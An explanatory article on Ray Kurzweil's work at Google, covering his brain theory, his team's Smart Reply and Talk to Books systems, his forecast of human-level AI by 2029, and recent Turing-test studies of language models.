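# Ray Kurzweil at Google: his language-understanding team and his forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045

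## Kurzweil's ideas, his hiring by Google and his roles there

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and author best known for his forecasts about artificial intelligence. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029, though he has defined that level in more than one way. He also expects that 2045 will bring a "singularity", his word for the merging of human and machine intelligence. Both forecasts are his own, not Google's, and he made them before he joined the company as a Director of Engineering in December 2012. Google hired him to build software for natural language understanding, which means getting computers to work with the meaning of text and not only its words.

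Kurzweil spent most of his earlier career building machines that recognise patterns. After studying at MIT under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, he started a company in 1974 that developed software able to read text in any ordinary typeface, when existing scanners could read only a few fonts. He decided that the best use for it was a reading machine for blind people, and in January 1976 he and the leaders of the National Federation of the Blind presented one, a tabletop-sized device that scanned a page and read it aloud. Another of his companies released a speech recognition program in 1987. From 1990 he also wrote books about the future of computing, including *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His plans at Google and his forecasts are both based on two ideas from his books, a theory of how the brain thinks and a claim about how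 fast computers improve.

### The hierarchical theory of the neocortex

Kurzweil set out his theory of the brain in *How to Create a Mind*, published in November 2012, a month before he started at Google. He argues that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, is a stack of about 300 million similar modules, each of which learns and recognises patterns. He calls this the Pattern Recognition Theory of Mind, though "hierarchical theory of the neocortex" describes it better.

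His standard example is reading. Some of the lowest modules respond to single pen strokes, such as a vertical, a diagonal or a curve. They feed letter modules, which respond to particular combinations of strokes and in turn feed modules for whole words. Signals also travel downward. If a smudge hides one "p" in "apple" but the other letters are clear, the word module makes the letter modules below it more ready to detect a "p", and these make the stroke modules more ready to detect its parts.

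Kurzweil thinks the same mechanism does nearly everything else a mind does, including memory and reasoning. He bases this partly on introspection. Most people can recite the alphabet immediately but stumble when they try it backwards, and he infers that the brain stores memories as ordered sequences. He also cites anatomical evidence that the connections in the neocortex form a regular grid, which suggests to him that all of it runs a single algorithm.

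If he is right, an engineer could copy the algorithm without copying the brain cell by cell, and the book describes how. The engineer would start with a software pattern recogniser and let many copies of it organise themselves into a hierarchy as they take in data. The copies would do this using hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer a hidden sequence (the words someone spoke) from a visible one (the sounds). The engineer would then tune the settings with genetic algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the best over many rounds, and add a module that searches what the system has learned for contradictions. Kurzweil had used hidden Markov models and genetic algorithms in his speech recognition business. He was much less enthusiastic about neural networks, which have since come to dominate the field and which his own team at Google came to rely on.

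Several reviewers criticized the theory. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, reviewed it for *The New Yorker* under the headline "Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind" and argued that little about it was new except the name. The neocognitron, a model of vision from 1980, had worked in much the same way, and the engineer Jeff Hawkins had for some years been promoting an even closer relative, hierarchical temporal memory. Marcus also thought that such a theory needed a working computer model, and pointed out that programmers had already built many machines along similar lines, often with poor results. That December, the interviewer Danaylov (2012) invited him to expand on the argument in *Gary Marcus on AI*. The philosopher Colin McGinn wrote that pattern recognition belongs to perception and leaves out emotion, imagination and intention, and the computer scientist Simson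 Garfinkel complained that nobody could test the theory.

Kurzweil's book already partly answered Marcus. In it, Kurzweil acknowledges that his approach resembles Hawkins's, but claims that hierarchical hidden Markov models are better at detecting patterns. As evidence, he cites his speech recognition products, which used these methods successfully. This is a reasonable defence of the methods as engineering, but it does little to show that the brain works the same way, because a program can recognise speech well by means that the brain does not use.

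Marcus seems to have had the stronger case on the biology. Two years later, in *The atoms of neural computation*, he, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean found "still no consensus" on whether the neocortex repeats one standard circuit, nearly four decades after the classic statement of the idea. They also found little evidence that such a uniform design could account for language or abstract thought. They wrote that comparable AI systems, such as deep neural networks, had made few inroads into reasoning or natural language understanding. But today's language models, which are stacks of nearly identical layers that learn from data, do both. Kurzweil's bet on uniform, layered learning therefore looks better as engineering than it did in 2012, though the technique that succeeded was the one he had doubted.

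### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's theory of the brain suggests a design for AI, but he bases his dates on the law of accelerating returns. This is his claim that information technologies improve exponentially, with a new technology taking over when an old one reaches its limit. A familiar example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the capacity of computer chips. Kurzweil treats it as one part of a longer trend in which relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then to individual transistors, then to integrated circuits, while the computing power a dollar could buy kept rising. In *How to Create a Mind* he expected Moore's law to end around 2020 and some successor to the chip to continue the trend. He argues that the growth reinforces itself because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next.

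The arithmetic is short. If something doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*T*)

A quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, in ten years and 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, in thirty. That is about a thousandfold and a billionfold. Someone who extended the first year's gain in a straight line would expect factors of 11 and 31. If the quantity doubles every two years instead, the exponential factors fall to 32 and 32,768.

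Rearranging the same formula shows why Kurzweil is so comfortable naming years. Improving by a factor *F* takes *T* × log₂*F*, where *T* is the doubling time. If he has underestimated the computing power a brain-like machine needs by a factor of a thousand, the machine would arrive only about ten years late at one doubling a year. An error in the doubling time affects the forecast more because it scales the whole schedule in proportion, and if the doubling stops, the formula can no longer give a date.

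The obvious objection is that the growth in affordable computation may stop. McGinn denied that Kurzweil had found a law and called the trend a "fortunate historical fact about the twentieth century". The trend also measures only how much computation people can afford, not whether they know what to compute. Kurzweil relies on his theory of the neocortex for that, so doubts about the theory also apply to any date that depends on it.

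### From a book draft to a job

By 2012 Kurzweil planned to start a company based on these ideas. He took the book to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, who read it before publication, according to *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview in the business magazine CSQ. By Kurzweil's account, Page replied that the project would need data and computing on Google's scale, that Google could not easily share these with an outside company, and that Kurzweil should do the work inside Google. They agreed on a one-sentence job description, "to bring natural language understanding to Google".

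Kurzweil announced on Friday, 14 December 2012, that he was joining Google. The Next Web's *Renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on machine learning* (2012) reported that he would start the following Monday, 17 December, on projects in machine learning and language processing. CSQ gives the start date as January 2013, but the December reports were published closer to the event. In his announcement, Kurzweil recalled predicting in 1999 that self-driving cars and phones that could answer questions would arrive within about a decade. He said that critics had called this unrealistic and that Google had since demonstrated the cars.

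In response to an inquiry from the news agency AFP, Google's research director, Peter Norvig, said of Kurzweil, "We appreciate his ambitious, long-term thinking" (*Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google*, 2012). Norvig added that Kurzweil's approach to problem-solving would be valuable to projects already under way at Google. He also praised Kurzweil's inventions, including the reading machine, but did not endorse a date for human-level AI or the singularity.

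In interviews early in 2013, Kurzweil said he hoped to build software that would understand the meaning of web pages and could therefore handle more complicated questions. Search engines of the time worked largely by matching the words of a query to the words on a page. In the longer term, he imagined a "cybernetic friend", an assistant that would, with the user's permission, follow their email and conversations, learn what they cared about and bring them useful information unprompted. He expected that within some years most search queries would be answered before anyone typed them. Google Now, an assistant the company had launched in 2012, already showed people traffic and flight information before they searched for it, but Google had not announced a product like the one Kurzweil imagined.

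### The post and the later title

Kurzweil was one of many directors of engineering at Google, though some journalists overstated his role. The Kurzweil Library, his own archive, has kept a headline from the time of his hiring that called him "Google's chief engineer". He was still a director of engineering in 2017, when the host of a Council on Foreign Relations event introduced him as "heading up a team developing machine intelligence and natural language understanding". That team had about 35 people, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed about 80,000. It had worked on Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, and was developing a more ambitious language project called Kona.

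Kurzweil did not run Google's AI research. In those years Jeff Dean led Google Brain, the company's best-known in-house AI group, and Demis Hassabis led DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Google merged the two in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. In August 2026 he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

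Kurzweil's title became "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary" after the 2017 event and no later than the first half of 2024, probably by the start of 2023. The earliest known dated use is in The Kurzweil Library's *meet Ray Kurzweil* (2023), a biography dated 1 January 2023, although his staff may have revised the text later. The website for his book The Singularity Is Nearer listed him under this title before the book was published in June 2024.

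It is less clear what the new job involved, because two sources describe it differently. According to the library's biography, Kurzweil and a team of programmers study how computers can process, interpret and use human language, which is essentially his 2012 assignment. The book's website describes his work as "looking at the long-term implications of technology and society", which sounds more like his work as an author. He may have moved from one to the other, or done both. Neither description includes any authority over Google's wider AI research.

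### His standing in late 2026

It is unclear whether Kurzweil still works at Google. He did in 2025, according to *2025*, a page on which MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences honoured him. That October, MIT News reported that he had recently become chief AI officer of Beyond Imagination, a robotics firm he co-founded, and that he "has also held a position at Google in recent years", which could describe a current job or a former one.

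Two biographies that appear to be more recent describe Kurzweil's job at Google as over. *Ray Kurzweil*, on the website of the speakers' agency Speakers Associates, lists him at Google "from 2012 to 2025". Simon & Schuster's author page, *Ray Kurzweil*, says he "served" there for 13 years, which runs to the end of 2025 if counted from December 2012. The page is undated, but it also credits him with 63 years in AI and a 36-year record of predictions. Kurzweil wrote his first computer program in 1963 and published his first book in 1990, so both figures suggest the page was written in 2026.

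On 3 September 2026, however, Subsense (2026) introduced him as "a principal researcher and AI visionary at Google". Subsense is a startup that hopes to connect brains to computers without surgery, by sending nanoparticles in through the nose and controlling them from a cap fitted with magnetic coils. It has got as far as experiments on mice. Kurzweil joined as a product and vision advisor, covering the company's long-term plans and possible uses of the technology beyond medicine. Oreskovic's Fortune article, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026), also called him a Google researcher, though that description may have come from Subsense. By 21 November, Fortune's editors were describing him in *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) as a futurist, researcher and adviser to Subsense, without mentioning Google.

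None of this is strong evidence. A speakers' agency is not a reliable source for employment dates, a startup has good reason to link its new adviser to Google, and a magazine caption can leave out a job that someone still has. No public announcement from Google or Kurzweil settles whether he has left. He held the Google post into 2025 and may still hold it.

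## The language systems his team built: Smart Reply, Talk to Books and Semantris

The best-known product of Kurzweil's team at Google is a version of Smart Reply, which offers a few short answers to an incoming email for the user to tap. Google's Gmail team and Google Brain built the first version, released in 2015 in an email app called Inbox. Kurzweil's group then replaced the method for choosing replies and brought the new version to Gmail in May 2017. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), the paper on the original system, has 11 authors, and Kurzweil is not one of them. He is the last of nine authors on the paper about its replacement, *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017). Two engineers, Balint Miklos and László Lukács, co-wrote both papers.

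The first version used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. After processing an email, it estimated which word was most likely to begin the reply, then each word after that. A network that can generate any sentence may produce phrases Google would not want to suggest, and Kannan and colleagues give "your the best!" and "thanks hon!" as examples. They therefore drew up a list of acceptable replies and had the program drop any partial sentence that didn't match the beginning of one. A separate network, which needed less computation, decided whether to suggest short replies to an email. By 2016 the system was helping with 10% of the replies people sent from Inbox on their phones, but it needed a lot of computation because the LSTM had to run again for every word of every reply it considered.

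### How the 2017 version chose a reply

Kurzweil's group built a system that ranked a fixed list of possible replies, so it did not have to write its own.

Suppose the email is "Did you print the document?" The program first breaks it into n-grams, which are short runs of words such as "print" or "did you". Each n-gram has an embedding, a list of 320 numbers that represents the text. The program learned these numbers during training, and related texts have similar embeddings. It adds the n-grams' embeddings together to get one embedding for the whole email.

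Adding up the n-gram vectors loses their order, though a two-word n-gram still records which of its words came first. To test how much the sum preserved, Henderson and colleagues had a simple network try to rebuild sentences from it. The results showed that the sum had kept most of the word order. The network reached a perplexity of about 1.2, meaning that at each word it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.2 equally likely options.

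A small neural network then turns the sum into a final embedding for the email, and a second network does the same for each candidate reply. A pair of networks like this is called a dual encoder. The program scores each match by taking the dot product of the two embeddings, which means multiplying them number by number and adding the results. For example, the dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Henderson and colleagues point to an earlier system from 2013, Deep Structured Semantic Models, that matched web searches to documents in a similar way.

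The design is fast because a reply's embedding does not depend on the email. Google could compute the embeddings for the whole list of replies in advance, so when an email arrived, the program only had to encode it and compare it with the stored replies.

### Training on other people's replies

The team trained the networks on about 300 million pairs of emails and replies, holding back 5% for testing. The data was encrypted, and engineers could inspect only statistics on sentences that many users had written.

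These pairs contain examples of right answers but no wrong ones. The team got wrong answers cheaply by processing the pairs in batches and treating every other reply in the batch as a wrong answer to a given email. For a batch of *K* pairs, in which email *x*ᵢ received reply *y*ᵢ and *S* is the score, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

Loss = −(1/*K*) Σᵢ [ *S*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − log Σⱼ exp *S*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) ]

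The bracket is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true reply when it has to choose among all the replies in the batch. Here is an invented batch of three, with made-up scores:

| Email | "Yes, it's done." | "Tuesday works." | "Lovely photos!" | Probability of the true reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you print the document?" | **3** | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
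| "Lunch on Tuesday?" | 1 | **2** | 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| "Here are our holiday pictures." | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0.42 | 0.86 |

The true replies are in bold. For the first email, the true reply's probability is e³/(e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 20.09/23.80 = 0.84, so the loss is −log 0.84 = 0.17. The average loss over the three emails is 0.48. A model that scored all the replies equally would have a loss of log 3 = 1.10, and a perfect model's loss would approach zero. The third email adds the most to the loss because "Tuesday works" scores as high as the true reply. If training raised that true reply's score from 1 to 3 and left the other scores unchanged, the average loss would fall to 0.25.

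Larger batches provide more wrong answers with little extra computation. With 50 pairs, the two networks encode 50 emails and 50 replies, and the dot products give all 2,500 scores. The team also tried a "joint" network that took in an email and a reply together. It could pick up subtler connections between them but would have had to run 2,500 times for the same batch.

To compare the designs, Henderson and colleagues mixed each true reply with 99 random ones. With batches of 25, the joint network ranked the true reply first in 49% of cases and the dual encoder in 48%. With batches of 50, the dual encoder reached 52%. Guessing would have scored 1%. These scores are hard to interpret as measures of quality, because random replies are often easy to rule out and a wrong pick such as "Thanks!" may suit the email as well as the true reply. The team used the test mainly to choose between models,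 and found that its results matched how users responded.

The training method also had a side effect. Common replies turn up in many batches, so they serve as wrong answers more often than rare ones do, and the model learned to mark them down. Asked whether someone had managed to print a document, it suggested "It's printed" and "I have printed it", where most people would tap "Yes, I did." The team corrected this by adding a bonus to each score:

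Final score = *S*(*x*, *y*) + *α* log *P*(*y*)

Here *P*(*y*) is a separate language model's estimate of how likely the reply is in general, and *α* sets the size of the bonus. The team tuned *α* in live experiments. The first Smart Reply had the opposite problem, because its LSTM favoured bland replies, which Kannan and colleagues had to penalise.

### What users clicked on

The team then tried successive designs in Inbox. For each, it measured the delay and how often people clicked on a suggestion when they saw one, and compared both with the first version.

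| Design | Clicks relative to the first version | Delay relative to the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Joint network scores every reply | too slow to try on users | 500% |
| Dual encoder makes a shortlist, joint network ranks it | 67% | 10% |
| Same, with the bonus for common replies | 88% | 10% |
| Same, with better-sampled data and extra features such as the subject line | 104% | 10% |
| Dual encoder alone | 104% | 2% |
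| Same, with faster search | 104% | 1% |

The faster search in the last row used compressed versions of the stored embeddings. It found 99.89% of the 30 best-scoring replies and ran more than ten times as fast as a search of the full list.

The improvement was almost entirely in speed. A click rate of 104% is a small gain, and Henderson and colleagues give neither the underlying rates nor a margin of error. Their abstract describes the quality as the same, but cutting the delay to a hundredth matters a great deal for a service with Gmail's traffic. When they announced the Gmail version in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, Strope and Kurzweil (2017) reported that Smart Reply accounted for about 12% of mobile replies in Inbox. That figure describes use before the Gmail launch, so much of the credit belongs to the first team.

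### The Universal Sentence Encoder

After the Smart Reply networks, which did only one job, the team's next project was a general-purpose encoder that other programmers could download and use for their own tasks. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes it, and Kurzweil is again the last author. The encoder turns a sentence into a list of 512 numbers. The team trained it on several tasks at once, including matching replies to messages, using text from Wikipedia, news sites and discussion forums.

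It came in two variants. One was a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, which represents each word using all the other words in the sentence. The other averaged the embeddings of single words and word pairs and passed the result through a simpler network. The 2017 Smart Reply had done much the same, but with sums instead of averages. The transformer was more accurate on most tasks, but its computing time grew with the square of the sentence's length, while the averaging variant's grew in proportion to the length.

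Such an encoder is meant to reduce the training data needed for a new task. Someone who wants a program to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones can start with embeddings that already capture a good deal about language and train only a small network on top. When Cer and colleagues tried this on a standard sentiment test with 1,000 training examples, the transformer variant reached 84.85% accuracy, while models without sentence embeddings scored between 66% and 68%. With all 67,349 examples, the transformer variant scored 85.38%, only slightly ahead of the best of those models at 84.90%. The averaging variant scored 77.47% with 1,000 examples and hardly improved with more, so with the full data it scored below every model without sentence embeddings.

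### Talk to Books and Semantris

In April 2018 Google released two public demonstrations of this technology, which Kurzweil and Bernstein (2018) presented in *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris*. In Talk to Books, a user typed a question or a statement and the program searched every sentence in more than 100,000 books for the ones most likely to follow it in a conversation. The team had trained the models on a billion pairs of conversational sentences.

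Kurzweil and his co-author, the product manager Rachel Bernstein, said the search had "no dependence on keyword matching". They also warned that it processed each sentence separately, so a good match could come from a passage about something else, and that it didn't favor famous books over obscure ones.

Gary Marcus, who had criticised Kurzweil's theory of the brain in 2012, tested Talk to Books with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?* (2019), they described asking it where Harry Potter met Hermione Granger. None of the 20 sentences it returned answered the question, and none came from the first Harry Potter novel. The program also failed to name the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980, presumably because no sentence in its books contained the answer outright.

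Their most damaging result came from rewording a question. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the 20 answers identified Judas. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", the number fell to two, and when they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", it fell to zero. They repeated the questions in August 2019 and posted the results on the website for their book, *Rebooting AI*. The program had improved on one Harry Potter question, but the number of answers identifying Judas was now three, one and zero for the three wordings.

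Marcus and Davis picked the questions themselves and tried only a handful, so their test does not show how often the program failed. It does show that wording still mattered a good deal, even without keyword matching. The failures are consistent with the model's training, since it had learned what people tend to say next in a conversation, and a plausible reply is often not a correct answer. Google Research's *How It Works* called the program a research demonstration, not a polished search tool.

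Google closed Talk to Books in June 2023 and sent its users to Bard, the company's chatbot at the time. According to a statement quoted by the technology site Neowin, the models behind it had gone on to power features in Google Shopping, Maps, Gmail and Hangouts.

Semantris, the other demonstration, was a word game. In its Arcade mode, the player saw a list of words and typed a clue for one of them against the clock, and the program re-sorted the list by how well each word fit the clue. For the clue "Sun", it ranked "Moon" above "Teacher". The Blocks mode had no time limit, which suited longer clues. Semantris used the same technology as Talk to Books, but odd associations do less harm in a game. The credits list Kurzweil on the Talk to Books team but not the Semantris team, and name Brian Strope and Yunhsuan Sung as leaders of the underlying search technology.

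### Do these systems support the brain theory?

Kurzweil linked this work to his hierarchical theory of the neocortex. Strope and Kurzweil wrote that human understanding of language had inspired the design. Smart Reply had two levels of modules. Separate networks on the first level processed the email's body and subject line, and another network on the second level combined their results.

Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, called the work solid engineering but considered the brain analogy too loose to mean much. Kurzweil supports the analogy by arguing that a hierarchy of modules suits language because language is itself hierarchical, running from letters through words and sentences to whole books. In their paper, his team also used the theory to justify doing without an LSTM, on the grounds that the modules can be simple and fast if the hierarchy keeps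 track of long-range connections.

Goldberg's view fits the evidence better. In Kurzweil's theory, signals travel down the hierarchy as well as up, but in Smart Reply they went only one way. Smart Reply's hierarchy also had only two levels, and the 2013 search system had used a similar pair of networks without Kurzweil's theory. In user tests, clicks rose from 88% to 104% of the old rate when the team added the second level, but the team also changed how it sampled the training data in the same step, so the published figures don't show which change helped. The theory may well have given the team a useful idea, but the success of Smart Reply is not evidence that the brain works this way.

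### Kona, Google Brain and later work

In 2017, the team was developing a language project called Kona. Google does not appear to have released a product by that name or explained what happened to the project. Engadget's *Google and Ray Kurzweil are making chatbots together* (2016) had reported that the team was building chatbots, including one named Danielle after a character in a novel Kurzweil had not yet published. The chatbots may have been part of Kona or a forerunner of it.

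*Smart Compose* (Wu, 2018) introduced Gmail's next big writing feature, which came from Google Brain and suggests how to finish a sentence while the user is still typing it. Smart Compose has to generate text, which the 2017 Smart Reply avoided, but it still borrowed from the earlier work. Brain's engineers found that a full word-by-word reading of the previous email was far too slow, so they averaged its word embeddings and passed the result to a network that wrote the suggestion. Wu credits Strope, Sung and Rami Al-Rfou, who all co-wrote the Smart Reply paper with Kurzweil, but not Kurzweil himself. The later technical paper, *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019), does not list him as an author either. It reports that the feature was saving users more than a billion characters of typing a week.

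Kurzweil is, however, one of about 60 named authors on *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the conversational language model that Google described in January 2022. Bernstein and two other members of the Talk to Books team are also listed. The list does not show what Kurzweil contributed, and two Google Brain engineers presented the model on Google's research blog (Cheng and Thoppilan, 2022, *LaMDA*). LaMDA was a transformer with up to 137 billion parameters that learned to predict the next word in 1.56 trillion words of text. It wrote its own replies, so it belonged to a different line of work from the dual encoders.

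Language models like LaMDA have since replaced the older method for writing replies, but it is still used to find things. In May 2026 Google described a model that places text, images, audio and video in one shared space of embeddings. It is meant for search, recommendation and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model before it answers. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, trained the model by treating the other answers in a batch as wrong, as Kurzweil's team had done with email. The model encodes the query and the document separately, though with one shared network instead of two. Sung co-wrote the paper, as did Daniel Cer, the first author of the Universal Sentence Encoder paper.

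## The forecast of human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI for 2029 since 1999, but his meaning has varied. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he meant that machines would routinely pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a human. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the vague question of whether machines can think. Kurzweil expected reports of machines passing it to be common by 2019, though not under rigorous conditions. He thought people would still argue in 2029 about how machine intelligence compared with their own.

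*The Singularity Is Near* kept the same test but made a stronger claim about what passing it would mean. Kurzweil wrote that a pass would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans", in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. After he joined Google, he often spoke about language instead, and said that by 2029 computers would understand it as well as people do. He treated this as much the same goal, because he thought no machine could pass a properly designed Turing test without that ability.

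By 2024 Kurzweil was using the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), and the change of terms caused confusion. That June, Marcus wrote in *The Great AI Retrenchment has begun* that Kurzweil had postponed his date to 2032 and lowered the standard to writing first-rate poetry. Marcus was relying on an interview Kurzweil had given to Steven Levy of *Wired*. Kurzweil emailed him a correction on 22 June, and Marcus (2024) published the email in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* and admitted the mistake. Kurzweil still expected AGI by 2029 and still defined it as AI that can do "any cognitive task an educated human can". He explained that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer.

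He gave a different definition in an interview with *The Guardian* published the same month. He said that human-level AI generally meant matching the most skilled people in a particular field, and that AGI meant doing everything any human can do, but better. He expected both at about the same time. By 2026 he was using AGI to mean expert ability in all fields, combined in one system.

A single system could easily meet one of these targets and miss another. A program that could pass for a retired bus driver through hours of conversation would pass a Turing test, and it might understand everyday language as well as anyone. But it would need no more medical knowledge than a bus driver has, so it could fall far short of the best doctors, and of an educated person in many other tasks. If its makers then gave it expert knowledge of every field, it would meet the strictest definition of AGI but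 might start failing the Turing test, because judges would not expect a bus driver to be an expert in cardiology, contract law and Sanskrit grammar.

### The argument for the date

Kurzweil's case for 2029 depends on three premises:

1. The price of computing keeps falling exponentially, as his law of accelerating returns predicts.
2. Engineers can estimate how much computing the brain does.
3. A machine with that much computing power and suitable methods of learning will acquire human abilities.

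He set out the estimate in 2002, in an essay supporting a bet on the forecast. He took the brain to have a hundred billion neurons, each with a thousand connections, and each connection to perform 200 operations a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

In *The Singularity Is Near* he used the rounder figure of 10¹⁶, which he thought was enough to reproduce what the brain does. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹.

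Kurzweil expected ordinary silicon chips to reach the 2002 figure before 2020. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 passed it in 2013, at about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The machine filled a room, and an arithmetic operation on a chip is only loosely comparable to a signal between neurons, but the hardware forecast was good. Nobody had human-level AI in 2013. Kurzweil had always said that software would be the harder part, so the 2029 forecast depends mainly on the third premise.

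Kurzweil thought the software was manageable mainly because the human genome is small. It holds about 800 million bytes of data, which he reduced to 23 million by removing repetition, less than the size of Microsoft Word. The genome cannot list all of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so he inferred that it must contain a fairly compact procedure for building a brain, which then wires itself largely through experience. In his view, engineers could work out the procedure with the help of brain scans, build a machine that followed it, and educate the machine much faster than a child.

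Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this step in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They were arguing against Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045, but if they were right, human-level AI by 2029 was even less plausible. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs the argument, human-level AI would need software from one of three sources: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent that engineers had built from scratch. Understanding the brain in time would require scientific progress to accelerate massively, but Allen and Greaves expected it to slow because of what they called the "complexity brake". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their observation that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge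 and their theories become more complicated. Evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for its own job, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying, since Allen cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil's more substantial answer again drew on the genome. He argued that it is far too small to hold a separate design for every circuit in the brain, so the brain must use the same designs over and over.

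Kurzweil's argument about the genome is a fair reply to the claim that every part of the brain is unique. But the size of the genome limits only how long the procedure can be, not how hard it is to discover, and a short program can take a very long time to find. Allen and Greaves could therefore have accepted everything Kurzweil said about the genome and still doubted the date.

They were less accurate about the option of building AI from scratch. Engineers made today's language models by training large networks on huge amounts of text, without first understanding the brain in detail. The complexity brake may well describe neuroscience, but AI has depended on neuroscience much less than either side assumed. That supports Kurzweil's third premise, though not his plan to get the software by studying the brain.

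### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil staked money on the original version of his forecast in a bet with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. They made the bet through Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation, and each defended his side in *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). Kapor predicts that no machine will have passed the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

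Turing left most details of his test open, so Kurzweil and Kapor had to agree on their own rules. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), a committee of three will pick three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they nominate, will sit on the committee and choose the third member. Each judge will interview the computer and each foil by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. The judges and foils may not use AI assistance, but the computer and the foils may lie about their lives.

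The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils. A judge can call all four candidates human, so the computer could meet the first condition but fail the second if every judge called it human but ranked it last.

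The ranking makes the test a little harsh, because even a perfect imitator would often fail a single trial. If the judges ranked the candidates at random because they could not tell the machine from the humans, the machine's median rank would be high enough in 9 cases out of 16, or about 56%. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the machine must pass. However, Kurzweil can call for extra sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, and one pass would win him the bet.

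Kapor thought a machine would fail the test because it lacked human experience. People have bodies and feelings and live in a physical world, and in his view they learn mostly from experience. Much of what they know is tacit, meaning nobody has ever put it into words, so a computer could not learn it by reading. To expose the machine, a smart judge would only have to ask about the things that matter most to human beings. Kurzweil agreed that emotion was the hardest part of the test. But he regarded emotional intelligence as another ability of the brain that engineers would learn to reproduce, and he expected virtual bodies to supply whatever experience a machine needed.

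### Have language models already passed?

Language models have passed easier tests. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge chat with a person and a machine simultaneously, then choose the human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its five-minute games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang, and in 36% when it was given only a basic instruction to seem human. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, which shows that judges could spot a weak program but that a fair number were easy to fool.

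Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran longer games in Finnish. The language did not reveal the machine, although they had expected it to. The table compares these tests with the bet.

| Test | Time | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor bet | 2 hours with each candidate | Three, whom a committee selects | No session on record |
| Jones and Bergen, first studies | 5 minutes for both chats | Students and paid online participants | GPT-4.5 won 73% of games |
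| Jones and Bergen, replication | 15 minutes for both chats | Paid online participants | GPT-5 won 59% of games |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes a game | Volunteers in Finland | Judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and unsure 3 times |

The Finnish games come closest in length to the test in the bet, but participants spent only part of that time asking questions. Each participant judged one pair of candidates while answering another judge's questions, and asked only about five questions on average. With 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges doing noticeably better than chance.

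Machines have sometimes failed longer tests. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) set no time limit, and GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, failed. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports that the judges identified it 97% of the time and argues that longer conversations give judges more evidence. The newer studies offer limited support for that argument. In the first studies by Jones and Bergen, judges did better against one model, Meta's LLaMa-3.1, in longer games, but it still passed when everyone had 15 minutes. Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, as future work.

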